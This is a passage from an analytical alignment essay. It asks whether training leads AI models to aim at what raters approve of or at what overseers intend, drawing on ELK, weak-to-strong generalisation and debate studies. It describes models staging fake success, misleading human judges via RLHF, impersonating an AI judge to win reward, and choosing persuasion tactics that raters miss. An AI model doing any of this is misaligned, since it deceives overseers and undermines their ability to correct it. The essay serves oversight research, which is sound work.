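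Christiano and colleagues treat this argument as secondary. A method that favours the honest reporter when the data is perfect would tolerate a small number of errors, and they think it is hard to say whether errors would be a serious obstacle before anyone knows how many the method can tolerate. In the example, it could tolerate 10 errors if its bias towards the honest reporter exceeded 114 bits.

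A model that acts can also increase the number of errors. Suppose plan B, the staged success from the earlier example, is available in 10 of 10,000 training tasks. Across those 10 tasks, a model that aims at intent expects 9.0 top marks from plan A, and a model that aims at approval expects 9.9 from plan B, an advantage of 0.9 marks over all of training. If the model becomes more capable and can stage success in 2,000 tasks, the advantage grows to 180 marks, even though the overseers are just as careful. A reporter that only answers questions about someone else's plans doesn't cause this growth.

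Timing matters for the same reason. A model that understands strawberries but not people can't use the observer's psychology to predict the labels. Arbital points out that the more complicated concept fits the labels better only once the AI is intelligent enough to understand the observer. Overseers could therefore try to establish the goal early, while the model is too weak to fool them, but this would protect them only if later training, with its own mistakes, didn't change the goal.

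Having the AI test its hypotheses by experiment wouldn't help. If it makes a plastic strawberry to find out whether that counts, the observer presses the button and confirms the wrong concept. The article suggests an AI could instead describe the possible goals to people and ask which one they meant.

### Repairing the ratings

Christiano and colleagues list several remedies for errors in a reporter's training data. Some of them carry over to goals better than others.

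The mildest version of this approach is to stop asking the reporter to predict exactly what a person would say. The trainers generate an alternative to the reporter's answer and penalise the reporter only if a human finds its answer unambiguously worse. Under the same rule for goals, overseers would mark work down only when they are sure that some alternative is better. This would remove part of the advantage of aiming at approval, because a slight preference for longer explanations or a more confident tone would no longer affect the score. But it wouldn't remove the 10 errors in the example, because a person who compares an honest failure with a convincing fake is sure that the fake is better.

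They also propose training an AI critic to point out how a human judgment might be wrong. The critic may often leave people too uncertain to judge, which is acceptable as long as they remain confident in enough cases. They mention a target of about one error in a billion, which they don't consider extraordinary if someone is highlighting possible mistakes. They expect the critic's task to be fairly easy for an AI that can predict both the truth and what people will conclude.

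This is the most promising of the remedies for goals, because it deals with confident errors directly. If a critic says that records are missing from the database, the overseers can check and then lower the rating or leave the task unrated. However, a critic that acquired its own goal from human ratings may aim at approval of its criticisms, and so have little to gain from raising a problem that nobody can confirm. It would help remove errors that people can verify once they know where to look, but leave in the more dangerous errors that people can't verify.

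Another remedy is to train the reporter on fewer examples. If it needs only 10,000, the overseers can tolerate any error rate well below 1 in 10,000. At the example's error rate of 1 in 1,000, they would have to stop after about 105 examples to have a 90% chance of making no mistakes.

Christiano and colleagues require that the method for learning faster not itself favour the human simulator. They don't want the reporter to learn quickly by sharing parameters with the predictor, because the predictor may already contain a model of people that the reporter could reuse. A goal might seem well suited to learning faster, since a pointer takes fewer bits to specify than a full copy of the objective, but a pointer depends on this kind of reuse. It links the model's choices to something in its world model, and a capable assistant's world model will include its overseers. The overseers also continue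 to rate the model after its goal has formed, so every later rating counts towards the total.

The last remedy is to look for surprising data. If a handful of examples determines whether training produces an honest reporter or a human simulator, those examples should have an unusually large effect on the reporter's answers where the two would disagree. Researchers can estimate these effects with influence functions, then discard the examples or relabel them more carefully. For goals, they could set up test tasks where both plan A and plan B are available, and search for the ratings that push the model hardest towards plan B. This should work about as well as it does for reporters while the errors are rare, but if staging has already succeeded in 2,000 tasks out of 10,000, the errors are no longer outliers.

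The Arbital article lists another approach, "conservatism", which leaves the ratings uncorrected and has the AI look for plans as similar as possible to the ones people rated well. If the strawberry always came from the supermarket in training, the AI buys the same brand from the same supermarket. This could keep a model near the cases overseers can check, where it makes no difference which target the model has. But overseers would lose the plans they couldn't have devised or followed themselves, which are much of the reason for wanting a powerful AI.

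If training favours approval even with perfect ratings, then improving the ratings won't change which pointer it finds.

### Successively better pointers

Hubinger's account of how a Luther model develops seems to offer a way around this. In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, the model can improve its pointer gradually. A crude pointer sometimes leads it to the wrong action, which lowers its performance, and gradient descent adjusts the pointer in response. He expects this to take many steps, with diminishing returns. He also assumes extensive adversarial training, in which trainers keep adding cases that expose a model with the wrong goal.

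An assistant's goal might refer to the instructions stored on a particular computer. The overseers can change what is on the computer while keeping their own instructions the same, which is close to a test that Hubinger describes. If the model follows the computer, it gets a low rating, and training could change its goal to following what the person at the desk says. When someone else sits at the desk, training could change the goal to following what Bob, the head of the company, says. When Bob misspeaks and marks the model down for taking him literally, the goal could change again, to doing what Bob would approve of when he sees the result.

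At each step, the overseers found a case where the old target and a better one called for different actions, and they rated the better action higher. To change the target from approval to intent in the same way, they would need a case where the model does what Bob would rate highly given what he can see, fails to do what he meant, and gets a low rating from Bob. No such case can exist, because Bob can't give a low rating to the action he would rate highly.

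The same argument holds more generally. Suppose training rewards a model according to *V*, the verdict overseers reach from what they see. Among models with the same knowledge and abilities, none can earn a higher expected reward than one that aims at *V*. Changing a model's goal from approval to intent leaves its reward unchanged in checkable cases and lowers it in cases the overseers get wrong. The change brings no increase in reward for gradient descent to reinforce, so the improvement Hubinger describes can stop at approval. Better-informed raters could catch Bob's mistakes, but the argument would then apply to their approval.

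A better world model doesn't correct the model's goal either. Hubinger's duckling, whose goal is to follow the first thing it saw, keeps following that thing even after it learns who its mother is. A model that aims at approval could likewise understand exactly what its overseers meant and still have no reason to aim at it. Hubinger regards the difficulty of specifying a correct pointer to the training objective as one reason to expect deceptive alignment, since a deceptive model uses all it knows about the objective without needing such a pointer.

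When every case is checkable, the same argument applies to a model that already aims at intent: perfect ratings won't push it towards approval. Overseers might therefore hope to get a model to aim at intent early, using a small set of very carefully checked tasks, and rely on that aim to last.

Whether this could work depends on what Hubinger calls path dependence, which is how much the final model depends on what happens during training. As evidence that path dependence is high, he cites a study in which researchers fine-tuned the language model BERT many times on the same data, and the resulting models sometimes behaved alike on new tasks and sometimes very differently. His evidence that it is low includes "grokking", in which a network trained on arithmetic does badly for a long time and then converges on the exact algorithm. He leans slightly towards low path dependence but considers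 both possible. If it is low, training reaches much the same simple solution however it begins, so a careful start would gain the overseers little. Later ratings and the bias towards simple solutions would determine where the pointer ended up.

### Students that copy their supervisors

The argument from rating errors assumes that models learn the mistakes of the people who rate them. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), the best-known test of this assumption, used small language models in place of human overseers to test how well a much stronger model could learn from the small models' labels.

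They first trained a weak model on correct labels and had it label new examples. They then trained a strong model, the student, on these imperfect labels. For comparison, they trained another copy of the strong model on correct labels to find out the best it could do. Their main measure is the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

(student − weak supervisor) / (strong model with correct labels − weak supervisor)

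If the supervisor scores 60%, the strong model scores 90% with correct labels, and the student scores 75%, the student recovers half the gap. A student that copies its supervisor recovers none of the gap.

The models came from the GPT-4 family and differed in training compute by up to seven orders of magnitude. On 22 language tasks, students recovered more than 20% of the gap even when their supervisors were very weak, and the largest students often recovered over half. On chess puzzles, students recovered close to none of the gap with the smallest supervisors, but could recover more than 40% when the two models were closer in size. Students did worst on reward modelling, where a model predicts which of several chatbot replies a person will prefer, usually recovering only about 10% of the gap.

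The students did copy mistakes. Burns and colleagues measured how often student and supervisor gave the same answer, and this rate was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy, which is possible only if the student shares some of the supervisor's errors. For example, if a supervisor is right 70% of the time and the student agrees with it 80% of the time, they must share a mistake in at least 10% of cases, which is at least a third of the supervisor's mistakes.

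Copying also increased as training continued. When the student was much stronger than its supervisor, its true accuracy often rose at first and then fell before the end of the first pass through the data. Stopping at the best point would have recovered about 15 percentage points more of the gap on the language tasks, but finding that point requires the correct labels. Burns and colleagues note that with unlimited data, such training should end in perfect imitation. This matches the calculation for the idealised learner, where a fixed error rate does more harm as ratings accumulate.

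More encouragingly, larger students agreed with their supervisors' mistakes less often than smaller students did, although they had more capacity to learn them. Burns and colleagues strengthened this effect by adding a term to the training loss that rewards the student for being confident in its own predictions, even when those predictions contradict the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median share of the gap recovered on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%.

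Burns and colleagues warn that this may not carry over to human overseers. Nobody had trained their students to imitate small language models, so the students may have had no ready-made way to predict the supervisors' mistakes. Future models, however, will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say. In initial experiments by Burns and colleagues with different kinds of errors, students generalised better when the errors were harder to imitate, which fits this concern. The confidence term might not help in that situation either, because a model that knows its overseers well could be as confident about their verdict as about the truth.

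Later theory supports the warning about too much training. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives upper and lower bounds on a student's error and traces the student's main limits to the weak supervisor and the training objective. It recommends stopping training before the student overfits to the supervisor's labels. For tasks where the model predicts a quantity, it also proves that under certain assumptions a student can outperform its supervisor by at least as much as the two disagree.

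These results don't measure what a model aims at, because the students only labelled examples and did not choose between plans. The reward-modelling task comes closest, since developers use reward models to train chatbots, but its "correct" labels are human preferences between replies. A student that recovered the whole gap would have learned what people approve of when they read the replies, which may still differ from what those people want.

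### Learning to convince the rater

In another experiment, the models did learn from reinforcement, and people then judged their work. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how often a model's work was correct and how often people thought it was, both before and after training. The first measure corresponds to *F* and the second to *V*.

The models answered two-choice questions about long passages, arguing for each answer, and wrote programs to solve problems. Each model had seven billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Thirty-five people judged the answers, taking up to three minutes on each, and ten students with programming experience judged the programs, taking up to ten minutes on each. The judges earned more when they were right.

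For the question task, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, one trained on human judgments of similar arguments and the other on general preferences between chatbot replies. For programming, they had too few human judgments to train a reward model, so they rewarded a program if it passed the two easiest tests for its problem. They chose this rule because their judges tended to check programs with a few simple tests of their own.

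Approval rose in all three setups, while correctness barely changed.

| Setup | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Judges' error rate, before and after | Share of wrong work accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward from similar arguments | 6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

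The judges spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model and still made more mistakes, so the extra mistakes did not come from less effort. The model's wrong programs could pass every test a judge wrote, although the model had never seen those tests. The programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so judges relied more on testing. When Wen and colleagues used true correctness as the reward instead, the models improved at the tasks, and their mistakes misled people far less often.

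In a later paper, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll cast doubt on the results for questions. They found major bugs in the code. The reward model received the question, the two choices and the argument, but not the passage, so it lacked the information to identify the right answer. The model in training received a shortened passage, and Chandna and colleagues estimate that in about 86–88% of examples the remaining text did not contain enough information to determine the answer. When they fixed the setup with the general reward, they no longer found evidence for the original claim. They do not dispute the broader idea that optimising for human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead people.

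With most of the passage missing, a model that aimed at the right answer could do little better than guess, so persuasion was almost the only way to earn more reward. In terms of the earlier example, plan A had hardly any chance of success. The results therefore can't show which target a model would acquire when honest work is also a realistic option.

Chandna and colleagues did not rerun the programming experiment, and its result deserves more weight, but it doesn't show that the model had a goal that refers to its judges. Training rewarded programs that passed two easy tests, and it may only have reinforced habits that help with easy tests, such as handling common inputs first. Programs written this way would also pass the simple tests that judges wrote later. Telling the model that its judges now test programs with unusual inputs, while changing nothing else, could distinguish these explanations.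 A model that aims at approval would change how it writes programs, whereas habits would persist.

### Acting on beliefs about the rater

The same idea extends to errors left out of training. Suppose a model learns from documents that its rater makes ten systematic errors. One might be that the rater gives higher marks to reports with long lists of references, even if the references are irrelevant. Researchers then reward the model for exploiting five of these errors and leave the other five out of training.

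If the model exploited only the first five errors, habits would be enough to explain its behaviour. If it also exploited the other five, which it had only read about, habits would not easily explain that. A better explanation would be that it aims at whatever the rater scores highly, and uses its beliefs about the rater to work out what that is.

Even that outcome wouldn't show how often ordinary training produces such a goal, because the researchers would have deliberately rewarded the model for using what it knew about the rater's errors. The rater's score is also a slightly different target from a person's belief that the work is good.

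If training only reinforced habits, overseers who made 10 errors in 10,000 ratings might teach a model one bad trick per error, and they could limit the damage by keeping errors rare. But a model that learns to aim at the rater's score may also exploit every other weakness it knows about, including some that never affected a rating in training.

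## Giving overseers better information

A model can gain by aiming at approval because its raters don't know everything that matters. One response is to get labels from people who know more. Christiano and colleagues consider labels from the person who carried out the plan, from people with AI assistants, and from people who have adopted the best predictive model a search can find. They describe a counterexample to each proposal. They don't apply the proposals to goals, so extending them to pointers is an inference.

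### Labels from the operator

In the simplest proposal, a trusted person operates the SmartVault by hand, tries to fool the people watching the video, and then labels the case. Suppose the camera has a hundred software vulnerabilities that a person could find. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and exploits number 9. An observer thinks of numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign that any of them was exploited, and concludes that the camera is working. The operator labels the case as tampering, so a reporter that simulates the observer gets it wrong and the direct translator gets it right.

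The counterexample is a reporter that simulates a more thorough person. It uses the observer's human concepts but does the best inference it can, as if the observer had checked all hundred vulnerabilities. It then recognises vulnerability 9 whenever the predictor does. If the predictor misses the tampering, the direct translator misses it too, so no training case favours the direct translator. The two reporters differ only when the vault's AI exploits something that human concepts leave out. Christiano and colleagues imagine an attack that uses an unknown fact about transistors to corrupt the computer's memory under conditions that look harmless to people.

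This proposal is harder to apply to goals, because the operator knows more than the observer only because the operator chose the actions, and a model with a goal chooses its own actions. Overseers could instead have people write the plans and train the model to choose between them. Someone who writes one plan that does the task and another that only makes it look done knows which is which. Or the person who sets the task could plant facts that the raters won't see. Before asking a model to tidy a database, this person might add 50 records that look like duplicates but aren't, and keep a list of them. Both methods are limited by which plans or tricks people can think of in advance.

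### Intentions recorded in advance

The operator proposal also has an advantage when the question is about goals, because people often know what they want from a task before it starts, even if they couldn't tell afterwards whether they got it. They can write this down and hide the note from the raters. After the task, someone with the note and the list of planted facts scores the result, and the overseers train the model on that score instead of the raters' verdict.

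This gets around the problem with Bob, the head of the company, who could never give a low rating to work he would rate highly. Suppose Bob sets the task, notes that no customer's record may disappear, and leaves the rating to a colleague who hasn't seen the note. The model deletes some awkward records and the colleague likes the tidy result, but Bob finds that 20 of the 50 records he planted are gone and gives the work a low score. Training then discourages the model from aiming at the colleague's approval.

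If notes and planted facts give the right label in the 10 cases where staging fooled the raters, those cases count in favour of intent. The penalty of about 114 bits then applies to the hypothesis that the model should aim at the raters' approval.

A note written in advance also protects against plan D, in which the model persuades the overseers that they no longer want the task done. People can be wrong about what they preferred earlier. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to choose the better of two AI responses. Four times per person, Wu used the next page to present the rejected response as the one they had chosen and asked them to justify the choice. They noticed only 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 noticed none. A considered intention is probably harder to swap unnoticed than a preference between two unfamiliar texts. For moral attitudes, Wu cites earlier work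 in which people missed 67% of swaps. Still, the result is a good reason to write intentions down before a model can influence them.

The note will be incomplete, because people leave out whatever seems too obvious to mention. Bob may not think to write that the backups should survive. If he scores the work strictly by the note, the model may learn to follow its wording even where it conflicts with what he meant. But if he fills the gaps afterwards, his judgment is again open to persuasion.

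Even if the note is complete, the model may still aim for whatever the best-informed available person would record about the result. This counterexample corresponds to the more thorough human simulator. Suppose the model preserves all 50 planted records but damages others in a way no engineer could detect. Bob checks his list, finds nothing missing, and gives a top mark. Because his verdict is now the label, the overseers have ruled out his colleague's approval as the model's target, but they haven't ruled out Bob's.

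### AI assistants for overseers

If the limit is what the best-informed person knows, overseers could try to raise it. Christiano and colleagues use "doing science" for all the ways people improve their understanding, from reading books to running experiments, and suggest that AI assistants could speed this up. These assistants might be built with methods such as debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a judge, or iterated amplification, which breaks hard tasks into pieces small enough for people to check. They assume that the assistants work and honestly describe what they find. An operator could then learn about the transistors, use them in an attack, and label the case correctly.

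"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" gives a counterexample in which the assistants need too much computation to teach people what the predictor knows. Gradient descent finds whatever predicts the data well, while science proceeds by steps that people can follow, and there is no particular reason why both should need the same amount of computation to acquire the same knowledge. For example, training a more powerful successor to AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, may take far less computation than training a system that can explain why a protein folds as it does. A solution to ELK has little computation to spare, so the assistants may use it up before people know what the predictor knows. Training could then produce a reporter that does the best inference possible with the concepts people have acquired.

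The claim about the resources required is only plausible, and Christiano and colleagues accept that a builder could defeat it by showing that groups of people doing science can learn anything gradient descent can. The claim is also less damaging when the concern is a model's goals, at least if overseers only want good behaviour, because they don't need to know everything the model knows. They only need to catch staging often enough that it is no longer worthwhile.

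Suppose assistants expose a staged result with probability *d* and never raise a false alarm about honest work. Plan B's expected approval falls from 0.99 to 0.99 × (1 − *d*), while plan A's stays at 0.90. A model that aims at approval will therefore choose plan A once *d* exceeds about 9%. On a task so hard that honest work succeeds only 30% of the time, *d* has to exceed about 70%. A model that searches for plans will also look for kinds of staging that the assistants rarely catch. If it finds one that they catch 5% of the time, plan B's expected approval is 0.94 and the model will choose it again.

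Assistance therefore moves the point at which seeking approval and doing what overseers intend lead to different actions, but it can leave the model's goal unchanged. A model that did honest work under good oversight may return to staging when a task is hard enough or the assistants are weak enough.

### What assistance does to human judgment

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a realistic assistant helps. The task was to decide whether 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models, each labelled by high-quality raters, were accurate. An AI system searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. It was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual people working alone. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, it was right 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for a majority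 vote of human raters.

Jain and colleagues then showed different groups of raters different parts of the AI's work. On those 280 sentences, seeing search results and quotations raised raters' individual accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict helped raters when the verdict was right, but when it was wrong they did significantly worse than raters without help. Raters who saw only the evidence improved when the AI was right and did no worse when it was wrong. The best combination used the AI's verdict where the AI was confident and gave the other cases to people who were shown the evidence, reaching 91.3% accuracy overall.

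This supports giving overseers facts to check instead of conclusions to accept. But in a later round, when the raters had more practice, evidence no longer helped, and showing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate. Even the best combination made mistakes on 8.7% of sentences, compared with 0.1% in the earlier rating example. The test was also easier than the problem discussed here, because nobody had trained the writer of the sentences to get past these raters.

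Debate adds an opponent whose role is to expose mistakes. In the experiment by Jain and colleagues, two opposing AI arguments didn't improve accuracy, but *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) found a benefit on unfamiliar topics in science and technology. Across its experiments, 507 people judged pairs of statements, one true and one false. Accuracy rose from 41.3% before a debate to 57.6% after it, while a single AI adviser arguing for one answer gave no improvement. The gain is substantial, but 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

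Skilled presentation can undo some of this benefit. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge debates about detective stories with known culprits. In some debates, one side used tactics such as needless jargon, extra length or logical fallacies. On average, these shifted judgments towards that side by 8.6 percentage points, whether or not it was accusing the right suspect. This figure covers only manipulations that the researchers selected because they swayed at least one AI judge, but a model that aims at approval would also select its tactics.

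The clearest evidence that helping overseers delays the problem comes from a training experiment, though the overseer was an AI. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve mathematics problems for the approval of a judge, a weaker model without access to the true answers. Without a critic, approval kept rising while accuracy fell. The model learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge, and these appeared in about 90% of its answers by the time training was 30% complete. With a critic that tried to expose mistakes, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with the critic, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% when training rewarded correct answers directly.

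When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge, the model learned to exploit it sooner, and an extra round of debate partly offset this. They also had to limit the length of the critic's comments, which were meant to help the judge, because in early trials the critic won the judge's approval in almost every case by writing at length. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes a similar pattern in earlier work on four oversight games. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in skill, but every method did worse as the overseen system grew stronger.

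### Adopting the best predictive model

The third proposal tries to remove the gap between science and gradient descent. In imitative generalisation, a search looks for the change to people's understanding of the world that would let them predict the data best. Let *c* be a proposed change and *P*<sub>H</sub> the probabilities that people, with AI help, would assign. The search chooses the *c* that maximises

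log *P*<sub>H</sub>(*c*) + the sum, over all training cases, of log *P*<sub>H</sub>(*w* | *v*, *a*, *c*)

The first term is higher for changes that people find plausible, and the second for changes that help them predict the rest of the video, *w*, from its first part, *v*, and the actions, *a*. People then adopt the highest-scoring change, operate the vault with their new understanding, and label the results. A reporter limited to the concepts people could have reached through science would get some of these labels wrong.

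This fails if the best predictive model leaves out the concepts people care about. The hope is that people would learn about transistors and keep their ideas of diamonds and robbers, but the change that most improves their predictions may discard those ideas. It may also keep the words and alter their meaning, which is worse if nobody notices. People could then predict the video perfectly and still be unable to tell whether the diamond is in the room.

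Christiano and colleagues don't think this settles the question. They compare the problem to being given the computer code for a simulation that we live in. Working out the code from scratch might take thousands of years, but if we had it running, we might find the part that corresponds to a table or a person much sooner, and the match might be obvious once we saw it. But they have no account of how people would recognise a correct match, and without one the search could produce the human simulator again.

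The same failure occurs for goals if overseers use the adopted model to judge plans, because they state their intentions in the concepts that may disappear. But imitative generalisation could also be applied to the goals themselves. Let *c* be a description of what the overseers want, scored by how well a person who accepted it could predict their ratings. "They want the task done, and they judge by what they see" predicts the 10 mistaken top marks just as well as "they want the task to look done". The ratings no longer favour the second description, so the choice depends on which one people find more plausible, and most would presumably choose the first.

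This avoids the 114-bit penalty because it separates what the overseers want from how they produce ratings. However, the search produces only a description, and someone still has to train a model to aim at what it describes. If overseers do this by rating the model's work, a model that aims at approval can use the description to predict what will please them.

### Familiar concepts and unfamiliar facts

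Ontology mismatch might seem less serious for goals, because the concepts that distinguish the two pointers are common in human writing. People often write about wanting things, being disappointed, and approving work and later regretting it. A model trained on this writing would probably learn to represent both intending and approving.

Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI that makes long-term predictions using alien principles of sociology that never refer to what individual people prefer or believe. Such a model might have no ready concept of intention for a pointer to use. This seems unlikely for a language model, which has to predict what particular people will write about their own wishes. Christiano and colleagues also warn that it may become unclear whether a language model uses words to explain its own beliefs or to predict what a human would say. A model's fluent talk about intentions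 is therefore weak evidence that it uses the same concept when it plans.

As in Demski's example of depression, the greater difficulty is identifying the facts that decide whether an intention was met. Suppose overseers ask for a drug that doesn't damage the liver, and the model predicts the drug's effects from features of molecules that chemists have no names for. The model may understand that the overseers want to avoid damage, but to serve that intention it must also work out which combinations of unnamed features count as damage. Predicting whether the overseers will give a trial report a good mark can be simpler, so approval may be the easier target even when the model has a clear concept of intention.

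Yet a model that already aims at intent is better placed to handle mismatch than a reporter, because it has a reason to improve the translation and can ask the overseers about unclear cases. A reporter has only the translation that training gave it. The main risk from mismatch is therefore that training finds the wrong pointer, and the risk is smaller for a model that already has the right one. Mismatch should matter little for tidying a database, where people can name nearly all the relevant facts. It could matter a great deal in research that people can't follow, which is also where they would gain most from a powerful AI.

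### Training for an ideal evaluator

Developers could ask a model to behave as if its overseers were better informed, instead of finding overseers who are. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, published in August 2026, tested this idea in two small experiments. The prompts described a flawed evaluator during training and a better one afterwards.

In the first experiment, the researchers trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on political texts written from four slanted perspectives, two progressive and two conservative. Each prompt included a label naming the text's perspective. After training, the researchers asked the model for an "unbiased" perspective, a label it hadn't seen before. An AI grader judged its answers to 1,350 new pairs of prompts from opposite political sides and found 64.8% of the pairs even-handed, compared with 49.8% for a model trained without labels and 49.4%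 for one trained with shuffled labels. The original model, which had no training on the slanted texts, scored 82.0% when given the same request, although it also refused more often. The labels thus prevented just under half of the loss of even-handedness that training on the slanted texts otherwise caused.

The second experiment is closer to the problem of approval. A seven-billion-parameter Qwen model had to tell a user whether an answer to a one-digit addition was correct. When the answer was wrong, the model earned 1 point for correcting the user and *s* points for agreeing, where *s* varied between 0.5 and 1.5. The prompt gave *s* as a percentage, called the evaluator's "suggestibility", which ranged from 33% to 100%. In the test, the suggestibility was set to 0%.

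| Training | Wrongly agreed with the user | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4% | 52.6% |
| No labels | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| Shuffled labels | 47.6% | 48.4% |
| Correct labels | 21.6% | 73.8% |

The average in the last row hides a split: six of the nine training runs learned to follow the label, and three did not.

The reward formula makes this result less impressive than it looks. Correcting the user earned more reward than agreeing whenever *s* was below 1, which was the case for about half of the training range. The model could therefore succeed by learning to be honest whenever the label was low, without generalizing to an evaluator better than any in its training. The researchers also chose which version of the model to keep by testing it at *s* = 0.25, within the range they had held out from training.

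Neither experiment involved a fact that the model knew and its evaluators couldn't check. A closer test would give the model such a fact in a task where hiding it had always been rewarded, then see whether the label for an ideal evaluator made the model reveal it.

Even if that worked, the model would be aiming at an imagined rater. It agreed with more wrong answers as the prompt described a more suggestible evaluator. A model aiming at the overseers' intent would correct the user's arithmetic however the prompt described the evaluator. The imagined rater's verdict would match informed approval only if the model imagined someone who knew every relevant fact and predicted that person's judgment correctly. It would match intent only if that person also wanted what the overseers want.

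*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* acknowledges a further risk that the model may use the label only to work out which real evaluator it faces. Since no ideal evaluator exists, the model might then ignore the description and behave as it would for the people actually there. The paper argues that the model will probably take the description seriously to some extent, because it has an incentive to learn about its evaluator from any available source. A model that aims at approval has the strongest such incentive, but it would also have reason to discount the label once it had better evidence about who was rating its work.

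## Penalising models for simulating their overseers

Overseers could also keep the labels as they are and change how training chooses between models that fit them equally well. Christiano and colleagues add a penalty to the reporter's training loss that depends on the reporter's internal workings as well as its answers. They assume perfect labels, so the direct translator and the human simulator answer the training questions equally well, and training should find whichever has the lower penalty.

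The builder therefore needs a penalty that falls more heavily on simulation than on translation. Christiano and colleagues try penalising complexity, computation, dependence on late variables, compatibility with many predictors, and inconsistency between answers, but they find a counterexample to each. They propose these penalties only for reporters, not for goals.

### Complexity and computation

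The human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people think, including their concepts, how these concepts relate, and how people draw conclusions from a video. The direct translator only needs to define each human concept in the predictor's terms, so a penalty on complexity should favour it. Common techniques such as weight decay, which keeps a network's parameters small, already penalise complexity. The builder can widen the gap by training a separate reporter for a single question, such as where the diamonds are. The translator then needs only a few definitions, while the simulator still needs the entire human model.

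The counterexample is a very large predictor. The length of the translation depends on the predictor, unlike the size of the human model. Suppose someone asks how many people are in a room. If the predictor describes the room as a set of solid objects, translation is fairly easy. If it describes the room in terms of molecules, atoms or fields, the definition of a person gets longer with each step, and may eventually exceed the length of the human model. Christiano and colleagues concede this example isn't very realistic, but they think translating from existing neural networks may already be quite complex.

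They make the argument more precise with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to three simple rules. In their example, people in this world see only the number of live cells in each block of 1,000 by 1,000. They think in terms of objects, and they know roughly how each kind of object moves and what it turns into. The predictor tracks individual cells. To translate, a reporter needs a description of the exact pattern of cells that makes up each kind of object, and its length grows in proportion to the number of cells. The description of how objects behave grows more slowly. If the objects are large enough, simulating the people takes less information than translating for them.

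A penalty on computation could favour the translator, because the simulator has to run inference over the human net to answer even one question, while the translator can look up what the predictor has already inferred. A larger predictor does more of this inference, so the translator's advantage might last as AI systems grow. But looking things up also takes computation, and if the predictor's net has 10<sup>13</sup> variables, a single answer may depend on a great many of them.

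The breaker's counterexample is that inference in the human net may take less computation than translation. A hard inference problem only favours the translator if it occurs in training and the predictor has solved it. Working out what an encrypted message says is hard, for example, but neither reporter could do it. The builder would need training cases where it takes a lot of computation to get from the video to the right answer, and where the predictor does that computation anyway. Christiano and colleagues can't rule out that such a dataset exists. They find this counterexample much less discouraging than the earlier ones, and think the penalty becomes more plausible when combined with consistency checks.

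### Late variables and other predictors

In the SmartVault, the predictor first infers where the diamond goes, then uses that to predict the video. The translator needs the diamond's location, while the simulator needs the video, which takes more computation to produce. Christiano and colleagues therefore suggest penalising the reporter for all the computation that went into the variables it reads. This is similar to attaching a reporter at every layer of a neural network and preferring those at earlier layers. The penalty must also cover the reporter's own computation, because otherwise the reporter could read only the earliest inputs and recompute everything else.

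Suppose a robber puts a fake screen in front of the camera and takes the diamond, and the screen rips long after he has left. An honest reporter can answer as soon as the predictor has modelled the theft, but the simulator can't answer until the predictor has computed whether the video will show anything suspicious.

The counterexample involves a more competent robber, who first tampers with the camera so that it will always show the diamond in place, and who will steal the diamond only if nobody can detect the theft. The tampering determines what people will believe before the diamond's fate is determined. A reporter can then save computation by answering "safe" as soon as it finds an argument either that the diamond will be safe or that people will believe it is. If this shortcut ever helps in a training case, training may produce a reporter that uses it, and that reporter will call the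 diamond safe as soon as the robber has tampered with the camera.

Entrants in the Alignment Research Center's contest tried to prevent this by restricting which variables the reporter can read. If the reporter chooses the variables, the competent robber defeats the method again. If the builder chooses them in advance, the breaker can describe a predictor that stores its beliefs as a list of sentences in its own language, so that nobody knows beforehand where a fact about the diamond will be. Choosing them at random is unlikely to help if simulation needs far fewer variables than translation, because almost any selection that allows translation will then also allow simulation.

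The remaining penalty uses the fact that a translation is specific to one language. The translator might check for a diamond in the room by testing whether the predictor's 38th and 187th variables are equal. This test would give nonsense with a different predictor. The simulator only has to find the video, so it works with any predictor that represents videos in the same way. The builder can penalise a reporter by the base-2 logarithm of the number of predictors it works with. If the simulator works with 2<sup>900</sup> predictors and the translator with 2<sup>100</sup>, their penalties are 900 and 100.

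A simulator can avoid this penalty by storing a description of the predictor it was trained with, checking whether it is attached to that predictor, and answering with gibberish if it isn't. It then works with only one predictor and gets the best possible score. Storing the description makes the simulator more complex, but perhaps not by much. A few short laws of physics govern a vast number of atoms, and a predictor based on such laws could be easy to memorise but still hard to translate.

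Two contest entries would also penalise a reporter if someone could easily convert it into one that works with many predictors. The Alignment Research Center's counterexample is a simulator so scrambled that converting it would be as hard as learning a human simulator from scratch. Christiano and colleagues still see significant promise in this penalty when the reporter is much simpler than the predictor, which they think is typical.

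### The cost of a human model

Penalising complexity is meant to favour the translator over the simulator, because only the simulator needs a model of people. But a system whose goal refers to its overseers' intentions needs one too.

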